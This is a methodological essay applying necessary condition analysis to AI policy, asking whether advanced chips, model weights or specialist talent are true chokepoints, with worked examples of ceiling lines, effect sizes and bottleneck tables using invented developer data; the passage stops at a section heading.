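# Necessary condition analysis and the search for chokepoints in AI development: chips, model weights and specialist talent

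## What makes an input necessary, and what makes it a chokepoint?

Necessary condition analysis (NCA) is a method for finding, from data, the factors without which an outcome does not occur. Jan Dul of the Rotterdam School of Management published its core paper in 2016, and hundreds of studies have used it since, many in business and management research. In a separate literature, AI policy researchers study a similar question about the inputs developers need to build an advanced AI system, such as chips, data and skilled engineers. If a system with a dangerous capability, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, cannot exist without one of these inputs, whoever controls that input might be able to prevent the system from being built. Nobody appears to have published an NCA study of AI inputs, so combining the two literatures means starting from the basic terms of each.

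### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition is a factor without which the outcome does not occur, whatever else is present. Dul (2026), in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, gives the example of university admission. A student without a high school diploma does not get in, however motivated they are. A diploma does not guarantee admission, since universities reject many applicants who have one.

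A sufficient condition produces the outcome whenever it is present. This usually takes a combination of factors. In Dul's example, a university diploma alone does not secure a place in a PhD programme, but a diploma with strong motivation, good grades and a recommendation letter does.

Running a particular chatbot, for example, requires the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. The weights are necessary because nobody can run that model without them, however many chips they own. They are not sufficient, because running the model also requires a computer. The weights, enough computing power and some ordinary software are sufficient together.

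"X is necessary for Y" is equivalent to "the absence of X is sufficient for the absence of Y". This matters for policy because someone who wants to prevent an outcome has to remove only one necessary factor, while someone who wants to bring it about has to assemble everything it needs.

Dul also allows necessity to come in degrees, so that a certain level of the input may be necessary for a certain level of the outcome. NCA measures this with ceiling lines and effect sizes. Most of the interesting claims about AI have this form, because everyone agrees that a model needs some computing power but people disagree about how much a given capability needs.

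A necessary condition also differs from a contributing cause, which raises the chance of the outcome on average and is what most statistical work looks for. Motivated applicants get into PhD programmes more often than unmotivated ones, but some unmotivated ones get in too, so motivation helps but isn't necessary.

### One route among several

An input can be indispensable to one way of reaching an outcome without being necessary for the outcome. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), which gives the standard account of this, the philosopher J. L. Mackie imagines a house fire that experts blame on an electrical short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, since the fire also required flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right spot. But it was part of a set of conditions that were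 sufficient together, and the others would not have started the fire without it.

Mackie's name for such a factor is an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Write A for the short-circuit, B for the other members of its set, and R for all the other sets that would start a fire. Then:

fire if and only if (A and B) or R

where neither A nor B is sufficient alone. Removing A closes the first route and leaves R open. Mackie adds that A might happen to appear in every one of the other sets as well, and in that case it is necessary overall. Dul describes INUS conditions as only "locally" necessary, and NCA looks for the overall kind.

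The difference is easy to miss when one route is much more common than the rest. Dul's example is the claim that attending an online meeting requires an internet connection. The claim is false, because colleagues in one building can meet over a local network without the internet. One repair is to widen the condition to "a digital network connection", which covers both routes, but Dul warns that a condition that is too broad explains very little.

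The same repair creates a worse problem for someone who wants control. Suppose a group wants a model that can help it write malicious software. It could collect data, hire a team and train a model on ten thousand advanced chips, or it could download an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and adjust it on a handful of chips. The ten thousand chips are an INUS condition, because the first route fails without them but the second doesn't need them. Both routes need "some computing hardware", so that is necessary overall. But the phrase also covers gaming PCs, which no government is going to keep from everybody, so the broader claim is true but doesn't identify anything a government could withhold.

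### What goes into a model, and what it takes to run one

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Much of the policy discussion uses this list. Data is what a model learns from. Algorithms cover the code that defines the model's structure and the procedure for training it. Computing power is the capacity to carry out the calculations, and for advanced AI it comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres.

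All three depend on skilled people. Sastry and colleagues point to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which its inventors produced from a new idea, using about as much data and computing power as people had before.

Some of these inputs depend on other inputs. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes these dependencies as a stack. A trained model comes from computing power, data and algorithms, computing power comes from chips, chips run on electricity, and generating electricity depends on mined and refined minerals. Necessity can pass through the layers of such a stack. If electricity is necessary for running chips, and running chips is necessary for training, then electricity is necessary for training. Dul points out that this holds when each input is simply present or absent but can fail when the amount of each input matters, so a shortage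 low in the stack does not automatically limit the output at the top.

Developers train a model by passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, which are the product of training. They measure the computing this takes by the total number of calculations, in floating-point operations (FLOP). They then usually refine the model further, which typically takes much less computing than the main run. Running the model after that is called "inference". A user types a question and the model computes an answer without changing its weights.

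Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, while running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen. They judged that most AI computing worldwide still goes on running models, because popular models answer so many questions. Amazon's cloud business estimated that running models, known as inference, made up 90% of its workload.

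The sentence "computing power is necessary for advanced AI" contains several claims. A company needs an enormous cluster to build a new frontier model or to serve millions of customers. A small group that already has the weights and wants to use the model for one project needs far less, which is a problem for anyone worried about misuse. Policy has mostly focused on building new models. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that governments designed their existing computing-power rules for training and typically set the thresholds without any assumptions about inference.

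### From necessity to control

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the stock examples of water and oxygen, which are necessary for human life. Oxygen is therefore necessary for AI research too, because researchers need it to live, but this doesn't help identify chokepoints.

Oxygen is a necessary condition for building advanced AI models, but a useless one for two reasons. Dul would call it trivial, because oxygen is practically never absent and so cannot explain why some groups build advanced models and others don't. Nobody can withhold it, either. Some conditions are not trivial but are still impossible to withhold. A working knowledge of how transformers operate is plausibly necessary for training a language model from scratch, and most people lack it, so the condition isn't trivial. But the research is public, and no government or company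 can take it back.

A chokepoint is a necessary input whose supply some actor can withhold from others. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes chokepoints as arising where a small number of actors control the flow of assets such as models, data, computing power, capital and talent. This description covers the power to withhold but doesn't guarantee that the input is necessary, since one firm may dominate the supply of something its customers could replace within a month. Akimitsu comes closer to the full definition in saying that a sole supplier of something a product cannot be made without also controls the product.

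Akimitsu also explains why the power of a chokepoint lies in refusing to sell. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a small rise in its price raises the cost of the product in proportion to θ:

∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

where C is the unit cost of the product and p the price of the input. With invented numbers, if a metal makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip and its price doubles, the chip costs about 0.1% more. Nobody changes their plans over that. If the metal is unobtainable, there is no chip at any price. Gallium is Akimitsu's real case: it is a negligible part of a chip's cost, China produces about 99% of the primary supply, and in 2024 China banned exports of it to the United States.

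### Why computing power stands out

The case for treating computing power as the chokepoint of AI comes largely from Sastry and colleagues, who argue that four properties make it governable.

Computing power is detectable, because large training runs take place in data centres that draw dozens of megawatts, and an inspector or a satellite can find most of these. It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is also rivalrous, meaning that while one user occupies a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. It is quantifiable, because chips have known speeds and officials can count them. Finally, the supply chain for chips is concentrated, with only one firm at some steps.

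The paper then rates the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same four properties.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model (weights) | Low | Medium | Low | High |

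Data and algorithms make poor chokepoints mainly because people can copy them at almost no cost. A developer can keep a method secret, but cannot withdraw it once it is published. The US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent is harder to copy, but it is also hard to measure (citation counts favour older researchers, for instance). Privacy and freedom of association also rightly limit how far a state may control where people work and what they think about.

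Model weights have the oddest profile. They are rated "high" for concentrated supply because few organisations can produce a frontier model. But the weights are a file, and someone can run a copy on so little hardware that the authorities would struggle to notice.

The paper acknowledges that this complicates its favoured comparison between AI chips and uranium. Both are hard to produce and possible to track, and decades of tracking uranium have probably helped keep nuclear weapons rare. But a would-be nuclear power that obtains a bomb design still needs enriched uranium, whereas someone with moderate machine-learning skill who downloads a model's weights can skip training, the step that needed so many chips.

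These ratings are the authors' judgements on a three-step scale, and they can change. Detectability would fall, for example, if developers learned to spread training across many small sites. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) concede in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, a shorter version of the argument, that as algorithms and chips improve, any fixed level of capability takes less computing power and so becomes easier to reach unnoticed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises policy proposals for repeatedly citing these properties while assuming, without demonstrating, that the technical means of control exist.

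The policy rests on the hope that withholding one input blocks the outcome, whatever else the actor has. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, expressed a version of this hope in about 2023, when he told an interviewer from the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, that he saw a favourable window for "end-user controls at the point of compute". Cloud companies would screen both their customers and what those customers run. The American export controls of October 2022 applied the same reasoning to a whole country by barring the sale of the most relevant chips to Chinese organisations. Sastry and colleagues are more guarded, and suggest that such measures may affect when a capability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads.

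Their four properties all concern the second half of the definition, withholding the input. For the first half they rely mostly on scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance on its training task improves smoothly as developers add computing power. Scaling laws are good evidence that computing power contributes to capability, but they leave open whether someone could reach the same capability with much less. Heim and colleagues mention AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins at a superhuman level but took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, roughly a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Whether AlphaFold 2 counts against the necessity of large-scale computing depends on which outcome is meant, and "advanced AI" is too vague to settle that.

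## How is a claim such as "advanced chips are necessary" made testable?

Nobody can test the claim "advanced chips are necessary for advanced AI" as it stands. If a developer produces an impressive model on a modest number of chips, a supporter of the claim can reply that the model wasn't really advanced, or that the chips were. The first stage of NCA, which Dul sets out at length in the 2026 book, rules out such replies before anyone collects data. The analyst defines exactly what the claim covers, tries to think of cases that would contradict it, revises or abandons it if there are any, and explains why nothing else could replace the missing condition.

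Dul wants analysts to state the claim before they look at the data, because data cannot test a claim that was shaped to fit them. Loose wording is also a problem. Dul and Jon Bokrantz searched the major supply chain management journals and found 157 statements that could count as theoretical claims of necessity, most of which nobody had tested properly. Words like "critical" and "key" make this worse, since "talent is critical to AI" could mean that talent helps a great deal or that AI cannot be developed without it.

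### What the claim has to name

A necessity theory in Dul's sense has four elements. The focal unit is the kind of thing the claim is about, such as a person, a firm or a country. The concepts are two characteristics of that unit that can vary, the condition X and the outcome Y. The hypothesis connects them, usually in the form "a high level of X is necessary for a high level of Y". The domain is the set of units for which the claim should hold. Dul's (2026) checklist for NCA studies, *SCoRe*, classes all four as must-haves, so a study that leaves any one vague falls below the minimum score for publication.

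Choosing the focal unit can take some thought. Dul's example is the claim that tall parents are necessary for tall children. The unit there is the parent-child pair, because only the pair has both heights. The chip claim has a similar difficulty, because companies hold chips, models have capabilities, and export controls apply to countries. Suppose a company in a country with few advanced chips trains a capable model in a rented data centre abroad. If the unit is the country, this looks like a counterexample, because the country has a capable model but few chips. If the unit is the development project, the case supports the claim, because the project had plenty of chips. The project is the better choice, since it has chips, staff and a resulting model.

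The condition needs the same care, because "having chips" could mean owning them or being able to use them. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. The US House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed it in a statement, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), as closing a loophole that had been open for several years. The loophole existed because a firm can train a model on chips it doesn't own, so a testable condition has to be access to chips, whether bought or rented.

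Both concepts must also be measurable, which is difficult for chips because records may be incomplete. On 3 December 2026 senators questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, about how many of its advanced chips may have reached China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, treats the question as still unresolved. A developer with no such chips on record might have thousands, and an analyst who records it as having none could mistake it for a counterexample.

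The claim that specialist talent is necessary can become circular. If "specialist" means anyone who has built an advanced model, no case could count against the claim. The analyst has to define specialists by something observable before the attempt to build the model, such as whether team members had trained a large model before they joined.

### Developing first, matching later and using

The choice of outcome makes the most difference. "Having a dangerous capability" covers at least three outcomes. A project can be the first to develop the capability. A project can build its own system with the capability after someone else has shown that it can be done. Or a person can use the capability, whoever built the system.

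The need for advanced chips plausibly shrinks from the first developer to followers to users. The first developer has nobody to copy. A follower can read published methods, wait for better hardware, or train on the leader's outputs (distillation). Someone who only uses the capability through a website needs no advanced chips of their own, though the provider does. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, reports a similar split. The analysts it cites expect difficulties for frontier training in China but see room for affordable AI services on domestic chips. The article also cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips, together with efforts to limit distillation, could widen the gap between leading Chinese and American models through 2027. A widening gap would be evidence about who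 develops capabilities first and how far behind the others are, but followers could still eventually match every one of those capabilities.

Possession of the weights is not a necessary condition in Dul's sense for developing a capability, because such a condition has to come before its outcome and the weights are produced by training. No case of a developer without weights will ever turn up, since whoever develops a capability first will hold the weights of the model that has it. Using a capability doesn't require possession either, because customers can use a model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) mentions brief curbs on foreign access to Fable and Mythos, two models from the American developer Anthropic that people abroad could use without holding a copy.

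Specialist talent is most plausibly necessary for being the first to develop a capability, when part of the work is finding out what to do. A follower may manage with competent engineers and good documentation, and a user of a finished product may need no specialist. These are guesses made without data, which is all this stage of the method requires.

Which outcome matters depends on the worry behind the claim. A government in a race cares about being first, while one worried about a terrorist group cares about whether the group can use the capability. Proof that only a huge cluster could have produced the capability would do little to reassure the second government.

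### Trivial claims, and capabilities nobody has reached

Dul then checks whether the claim is worth testing. Dul calls it trivial if there are no cases with the outcome or no cases without the condition.

Electricity, like oxygen, fails on the second question because every AI project has some, but the amount can still matter. *Data analysis*, a chapter of an online guide to NCA, suggests that a condition may count as trivial when most cases already have more of it than the outcome requires. "Some electricity" is trivial on that test, but few organisations have a hundred megawatts at a single site.

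Whether a necessary condition is trivial also depends on the domain. The few companies that build the largest models all have large numbers of advanced chips, so a study confined to them would include no cases without the condition and could not show what happens to a project that lacks chips. A useful domain has to include projects that tried to build models with fewer advanced chips.

The other kind of triviality arises when the outcome hardly ever happens. Dul's example is the claim that good food throughout life is necessary for reaching the age of 125. The claim is reasonable, but almost nobody has lived that long, so it can hardly be checked. Claims about many of the AI capabilities that people worry about most have the same problem, because no system has those capabilities yet.

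Fujita and Kusano, whose work Dul describes, asked what had to be in place for a Japanese prime minister to make a controversial visit to the Yasukuni Shrine. They expected three necessary conditions: a conservative ruling party, a popular government and a perceived threat from China. Of 22 cabinets between 1986 and 2014, five had a prime minister who made the visit, and all three conditions were present each time. In the other 17, at least one condition was missing and no visit took place. The five visits were the main test of the claim, since any one of them would have refuted it if a condition had been absent. Schneider (2008), reviewing *Necessary Conditions*, a collection edited by Gary Goertz and Harvey Starr, notes that testing necessity requires choosing cases because they have the outcome, although the standard advice to graduate students is to avoid doing so.

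If nobody has reached a capability, an analyst has no successful cases to select. Confirming that no project without advanced chips has the capability would not show that the chips are necessary, because projects with advanced chips don't have it either. The same check would support any proposed condition.

In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds place recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, at the center of the American debate over technology controls. AI systems already do part of this work, but there appears to be no public case of a system that designs its successors without human researchers. The claim that such a system would need advanced chips may well be true, and it matters to a government that wants to keep the number of cases at zero, but it can't be tested on cases. Support for it has to come from an argument about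 how such a system would work, or from evidence about some lesser capability that already exists.

### Looking for counterexamples

If a claim passes the triviality check, Dul asks whether every imaginable case with the outcome has the condition, and whether every imaginable case without the condition lacks the outcome. These questions are logically equivalent, but asking both helps because people think of different cases for each.

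Every customer of an online AI service is a counterexample to the claim that possessing a model's weights is necessary for using its capabilities. These customers far outnumber the people who run models from their own copies. Dul's rule is to reject a claim when counterexamples are common, but the analyst can start again with a different claim if the counterexamples share a feature. Here the shared feature is that somebody else holds the weights and runs the model for the customer.

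The claim that Nvidia's newest chip is necessary for being the first to develop a capability is also easy to challenge. Google designs its own AI chips, so it is easy to imagine a leading model trained without Nvidia's. A project could also use a larger number of last year's chips.

One way to test the claim that specialist talent is necessary is to imagine a group of ordinary programmers who have never trained a large model. They follow published instructions and ask an AI system for help when they get stuck. They could plausibly match a capability that is several years old. It is less plausible that they would be the first to reach a new one, though this becomes more plausible as AI systems take over more of the research.

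The weakness of this procedure is that it depends on what the analyst knows. Failing to think of a counterexample is weak evidence that none exists, especially in a field where a new training method can appear at any time. Dul accepts that later data may include cases that nobody foresaw.

When counterexamples are possible but rare, the analyst has to decide whether to tolerate them. Under what Dul calls the deterministic view, a single genuine exception refutes the claim. Under the "typicality" view, the claim becomes "without X, almost always no Y", and the analyst may treat a rare exception as a special case worth studying separately. Dul leaves the choice to the analyst but suggests the deterministic view for domains with few cases. Frontier AI is such a domain. There is a further reason to be strict when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, because a single project that gets through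 may cause it. "Almost always" might be good enough for an export control meant to hold back a whole industry.

### Three repairs and what they cost

An analyst who finds a few counterexamples can often save the claim by redefining part of it. Dul describes three ways to do this.

The analyst can broaden the condition. *Theory*, a chapter from the same online guide, gives the example of apple pie. An apple is necessary for an apple pie, but a green apple is not, because a red one will do. Similarly, the analyst can broaden "Nvidia's newest chip" to "advanced AI chips", and then to "computing power". Each step covers some of the earlier counterexamples and makes the claim more plausible. But, as with "some computing hardware", the broader condition explains less and is harder to withhold. One company can refuse to sell its newest chip, and a few governments acting together might restrict advanced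 AI chips in general, but no one controls all computing power.

An analyst can also narrow the outcome. In Dul's example, the claim that attending an online meeting requires an internet connection fails for colleagues on a local network, but it holds if the outcome becomes attending a *public* online meeting. Similarly, the chip claim becomes more plausible if "developing an advanced model" becomes "being first to develop a given capability". But the narrower claim no longer covers cases that may matter, such as a group that matches the capability a year later and misuses it. The outcome can also be narrowed until the claim is true by definition and needs no study. For example, carrying out a training run of 10²⁶ operations requires enough computing power for 10²⁶ operations.

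The third repair is to narrow the domain. *Theory* gives the example of the claim that understanding English is necessary for reading the guide itself. Someone could read it in translation, so the analyst limits the claim to readers of the original. The claim about chips could be limited to projects that train a general-purpose language model from scratch, which excludes specialised systems and projects that start from a downloaded model. Dul finds this repair reasonable, since few claims hold everywhere, and accepts that the result is less general. That loss is acceptable for a researcher, but it matters more to a regulator if the excluded groups are the ones the regulator is worried about.

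If a claim has been narrowed to exclude counterexamples, broadening it again brings them back. For example, a study might support the claim that "access to many advanced chips is necessary for developing this capability first". A minister who then announced that chips are necessary for dangerous AI would have broadened the outcome. An analyst who redefines "advanced" after a surprising model appears has replaced the claim with a new one, which must be tested on new cases.

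### Why nothing can compensate

A claim that passes all these checks still needs a causal explanation. Dul says this should cover how the condition makes the outcome possible, why its absence prevents the outcome, and why no substitute would work.

The chip claim does well on the first two points. Advanced chips do many of the calculations in training at once. A single computer that performed ten trillion operations a second would need about 30,000 years for the roughly 10²⁵ operations behind GPT-4. But this arithmetic shows only that slow hardware cannot do the same calculation in time, and a better algorithm might need only a fraction of the operations. A follower can also substitute distillation or downloaded weights. If the outcome is being first to reach a capability, only better algorithms remain as a substitute, because no earlier model has that capability for a developer to copy.

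Dul also asks whether the condition is necessary for starting the outcome or for keeping it going. A match is necessary to light a fire but not to keep it burning, whereas oxygen is necessary for both. The large cluster that trains a model is like the match, while the weights and the few chips that run it are more like the oxygen. Taking away the cluster would therefore not stop a model that has already been trained from running.

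Necessity can also change over time. Dul suggests that attention to sustainability may once have been unnecessary for a company's success but may be essential now. In AI the opposite often happens, as better methods reduce what a given capability requires. The domain of a claim about AI inputs should therefore include a date.

The table states the three claims in a form that cases could refute. The chip claim still needs a number for "large", because a continuous scale has no marked point where "large" begins, as Schneider observes about rich and poor countries. NCA can deal with this by measuring how much of a condition each level of the outcome requires.

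| | Advanced chips | Possession of the weights | Specialist talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal unit | A development project | A user paired with one particular model | A development project |
| Condition | Access to a large number of advanced AI chips, owned or rented | A copy of that model's weights | At least one member who has trained a large model before |
| Outcome | Being first to reach a named capability | Using the model when nobody else can cut off the use | Being first to reach a named capability |
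| Domain | Projects training a general-purpose language model from scratch, 2023–2026 | Models that have finished training | Projects up to 2026 in which people direct the research |
| Why nothing compensates | Slower hardware takes too long, and there is no earlier model to copy (better algorithms are the open question) | Anyone else who runs the model can stop running it | The project needs methods that nobody has yet written down |
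| Case that would refute it | A project that gets there first with few advanced chips | A user who runs the model independently without a copy | A team of newcomers that gets there first |

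## How does necessary condition analysis measure necessity in data?

The chip claim still lacks a number for "large". To find one, an analyst using NCA plots the cases and looks for a region that should be empty if the claim is true.

With yes-or-no data, the plot is a table of four cells. Dul's 2016 article introducing the method uses the example of the 342 students who applied to Berkeley's graduate programme in sociology in 2009. The programme admitted 34 of the 243 applicants who had scored at least 620 on the quantitative part of the GRE, a standard entrance test, and one of the 99 who had scored less. A good score was far from sufficient, since 86% of the applicants who had one were rejected. The evidence that it was necessary is the nearly empty cell for applicants who were admitted with a low score. A faculty member had vouched for the mathematical ability of the one student in that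 cell, and the programme gave this more weight than the test. As with the visits to the Yasukuni Shrine, the failures don't test the claim, because a rejected applicant is consistent with it whatever their score.

Training compute and capability both vary by degree, so the empty cell becomes an empty corner on a scatter plot. The analyst plots each case as a dot, with the input increasing from left to right and the outcome from bottom to top. Dots in the upper left would be cases with a low input and a high outcome, so there should be none if a high outcome requires a lot of the input. Most of the method deals with finding where that empty corner ends.

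### Drawing the ceiling line

Suppose seven developers have each trained one model, and an evaluator has scored the models on a test of some dangerous capability. The developers and all their numbers are invented.

| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Power of ten | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²³ | 23 | 20 |
| B | 10²⁴ | 24 | 45 |
| C | 10²⁵ | 25 | 60 |
| D | 10²⁶ | 26 | 85 |
| E | 10²⁷ | 27 | 95 |
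| F | 10²⁶ | 26 | 50 |
| G | 10²⁷ | 27 | 70 |

The plot uses the power of ten, so each step to the right means ten times as much computing.

The analyst starts by drawing a box around the area where cases could lie. Here it runs from 23 to 27 horizontally and from 20 to 95 vertically, the lowest and highest values in the data. Dul also accepts a box based on theory, for example if the test can only give scores between 0 and 100. The analyst needs this box because NCA measures the empty corner as a share of it. Training compute has no obvious maximum, so in a real study the right-hand edge would often be the largest training run so far.

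Next the analyst finds the peers, the cases on the upper-left border. A case is a peer if no other case did at least as well with the same amount of the input or less. A, B, C, D and E are peers. F is not, because D scored 85 with the same computing power. G is not, because E beat it with the same amount and D beat it with a tenth as much.

The stepped ceiling line joins the peers. It starts at A and runs level at 20 until it is directly below B, where it climbs to 45. It then runs level until it is below C, and so on up to E. As a formula:

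f(x) = yᵢ for xᵢ ≤ x < xᵢ₊₁

where (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the peers from left to right. No case can lie above this line, because any such case would be a peer and the line would go through it.

Dul took the technique from economists, who use it to find the factories that get the most output from their inputs. It is called "ceiling envelopment with free disposal hull", or CE-FDH. "Free disposal" is the assumption that extra input never reduces the achievable output, so the line never falls. For example, a developer that scored 60 with 10²⁵ FLOP could have scored 60 with more by leaving the extra chips idle. Gary Goertz, Tony Hak and Dul had earlier filled the empty corner with rectangles by hand. The resulting shape was similar but depended on who chose the rectangles.

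Cases below the line have no influence on it. Dul's standard example covers 28 countries, where the condition is the individualism of a country's culture and the outcome is its innovation performance. Five of the countries (South Korea, Japan, Finland, Sweden and the United States) fix the entire stepped line, so a measurement error in one of them could change it considerably. The other 23 could move anywhere beneath the line without changing it.

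### The effect size

The effect size, d, is the area of the empty corner, C, divided by the area of the box, S (for "scope"):

d = C / S

In the invented example, the box has an area of 4 × 75 = 300. The area under the stepped line is made up of four strips, each one unit wide, with heights of 0, 25, 40 and 65 measured from the bottom of the box, for a total of 130. The empty corner has the remaining area of 170, so d = 170/300, or about 0.57.

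An effect size (d) of 0 means there is no empty corner, so even the cases with the least input can reach the highest outcome. The larger d is, the more the input limits the outcome over the range in the box. d does not measure the share of capability that computing power explains or the probability that computing power is necessary.

Dul (2016) suggests calling an effect below 0.1 small, one from 0.1 to 0.3 medium, one from 0.3 to 0.5 large, and one of 0.5 or above very large. Dul calls such general labels "disputable", because the same effect can be large in one context and small in another, and offers them only to researchers who want a general benchmark anyway. For a yes-or-no verdict, Dul proposes rejecting the claim of necessity if d is below 0.1. Of more than 150 effect sizes Dul had from various studies, about half were small, 40% were medium and 10% were large. The invented 0.57 is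 therefore much higher than a real study would normally find.

The value of d also depends on the limits of the box. If the analyst uses the test's possible score range of 0 to 100 instead of the observed range of 20 to 95, d is 0.48 for the same seven developers.

The scale affects d even more. With plain FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of powers of ten, nearly the whole width of the box lies between D and E, and d falls to 0.17, which turns a "very large" effect into a "medium" one. Dul advises against rescaling data, such as by taking logarithms, unless the claim is about the rescaled number, as when the logarithm of GDP represents a country's prosperity. A similar case can be made for training compute, since developers usually compare runs by how many times larger one is than another. But the analyst should choose the scale before seeing the results. For anyone setting a threshold,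 the stepped line is more useful than d. It passes through the same five peers on either scale, so the computing power it implies each score needs does not change.

### A straight line instead of steps

Steps can look arbitrary. Nothing special presumably happens at exactly 10²⁵ FLOP; that is just where developer C happened to be. The usual alternative is a straight line through the peers, which Dul calls "ceiling regression", or CR-FDH. The analyst takes only the peers and fits the line that minimises the squared vertical distances to them. For A to E, it is:

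y = 61 + 19(x − 25)

so each tenfold increase in computing power raises the ceiling by 19 points. This line enters the box on the left at a score of 23 and reaches the top, at 95, when x is about 26.8. The corner above it is a triangle with a height of 72 and a width of about 3.8. Its area is about 136, so d is about 0.45.

A straight ceiling line usually gives a smaller effect size (d) than a stepped one. In the data on 28 countries, d is 0.31 with the straight line and 0.42 with the stepped line. A straight line between opposite corners of the box cuts it in half, and Dul gives 0.5 as the maximum d for a straight ceiling.

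The straight line is a trend through the peers, so some of them usually end up above it, as B and D do in the example. At 10²⁶ FLOP the line is at a score of 80, and D scored 85. Dul's 2026 book lists eight measures of how well a line fits, including the percentage of cases on or below it (the "ceiling accuracy"), which should be about 95% or more. Here it is five out of seven, or 71%. Another measure, "purity", equals 1 for a case on or below the line and falls as the case moves further into the corner above it. B and D both have a purity of about 0.99. With a cut-off of 0.9, which Dul uses as an example, an analyst would treat them as noise around the line and not as real exceptions.

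The stepped line is the better choice for these data. Dul prefers it when the data set is small or the border isn't straight. The straight line has advantages when there are many cases and each measurement is a little uncertain, because a single error moves it less.

### From the line to a requirement

The ceiling line can be read in the other direction, from an outcome to the input it requires. To find what a score of 80 requires, the analyst goes across from 80 until reaching the line and then down to the horizontal axis. A bottleneck table lists the results for a range of outcomes. For the seven developers, it looks like this:

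| Capability score | Minimum compute, stepped line (FLOP) | Minimum compute, straight line (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Not necessary | Not necessary |
| 40 | 10²⁴ | 7.8 × 10²³ |
| 60 | 10²⁵ | 8.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 80 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 95 | 10²⁷ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |

"Not necessary" means that even the lowest amount of computing power in the data, 10²³ FLOP, is enough for that score, not that a developer could reach it with none.

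Both lines give 10²⁶ FLOP as the requirement for a score of 80. On the stepped line, this is because D used the least computing power of the cases that scored 80 or more. No case used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the true requirement could be lower. The stepped line can change level only where there is a case, and the cases here are a factor of ten apart.

F and G show that computing power isn't sufficient for a high score. F had the 10²⁶ FLOP that a score of 80 requires but scored 50. G had ten times as much and scored only 70. In a study of average effects, these two would be evidence against the importance of computing power. They aren't evidence against its necessity, because neither got a high score with little computing power. A developer that scored 80 with 10²⁴ FLOP would be evidence against its necessity.

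The table also shows that, on the straight line, the highest score in the data requires 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so no score in the box requires more computing power than that. Dul calls this "condition inefficiency". In one of Dul's examples, the top third of the condition's range is unnecessary even for the best outcome. If that were true of an input, a government could cut a developer's supply from the top of the range to two-thirds of the way up without lowering the ceiling.

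### Several conditions at once

With several candidate conditions, the analyst draws a plot and ceiling line for each, then lists the requirements in one table. Dul's 2016 article does this for 108 sales representatives at an American food manufacturer. Their supervisors rated their sales ability, and a personality test measured four traits. The numbers below are percentages of the range observed for each variable, and "NN" means "not necessary".

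| Sales ability | Ambition | Sociability | Interpersonal sensitivity | Learning approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | NN | NN | NN | NN |
| 60 | 17 | NN | 3 | 1 |
| 70 | 29 | 23 | 15 | 18 |
| 80 | 42 | 48 | 27 | 35 |
| 100 | 67 | 98 | 51 | 68 |

Someone who scores 20 on all four traits can reach a sales ability of 60 but not 70, because 70 requires an ambition of 29 and a sociability of 23. Becoming more sensitive to other people wouldn't help, since ambition and sociability would still be too low. No condition is necessary at low levels of the outcome, and more become necessary as the target rises. The condition with the highest threshold can also change, from ambition at a sales ability of 70 to sociability at 80.

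In general, the outcome can be no higher than the lowest of the separate ceilings:

y ≤ min{f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂), …}

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the amounts of each condition and f₁, f₂ and so on are their ceiling lines.

Withholding an input may therefore fail to hold a developer back. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that F's team is so inexperienced that its experience caps its score at 50. F's computing power would allow 85, but F scored 50. If a government cuts F's computing power to a tenth, the ceiling for computing drops to 60. F can still score 50, so the control has no effect on its capability. The same control would lower D's score by at least 25 points.

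Each ceiling line shows the best result possible with a given amount of one input when everything else is as favourable as it could be. Dul compares this to looking at a volcano from the side. The volcano's height depends on two horizontal coordinates, but an observer looking along one of them sees only an outline, which shows the greatest height at each point along the other.

The formula is weaker than it looks because each ceiling assumes a full supply of the other inputs. The lowest ceiling is therefore an upper limit that may be out of reach, although Dul describes it as the maximum possible outcome. Suppose the true limit on the outcome is x₁ + x₂, with each input running from 0 to 1. A case with half of each input can reach at most 1, but both of its ceilings are 1.5, because each is calculated with the other input at 1. A developer that is mediocre in everything may therefore fall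 well short of all its ceilings. How this kind of trade-off between inputs affects a finding of necessity is a large, separate question.

### Why regression gives a different answer

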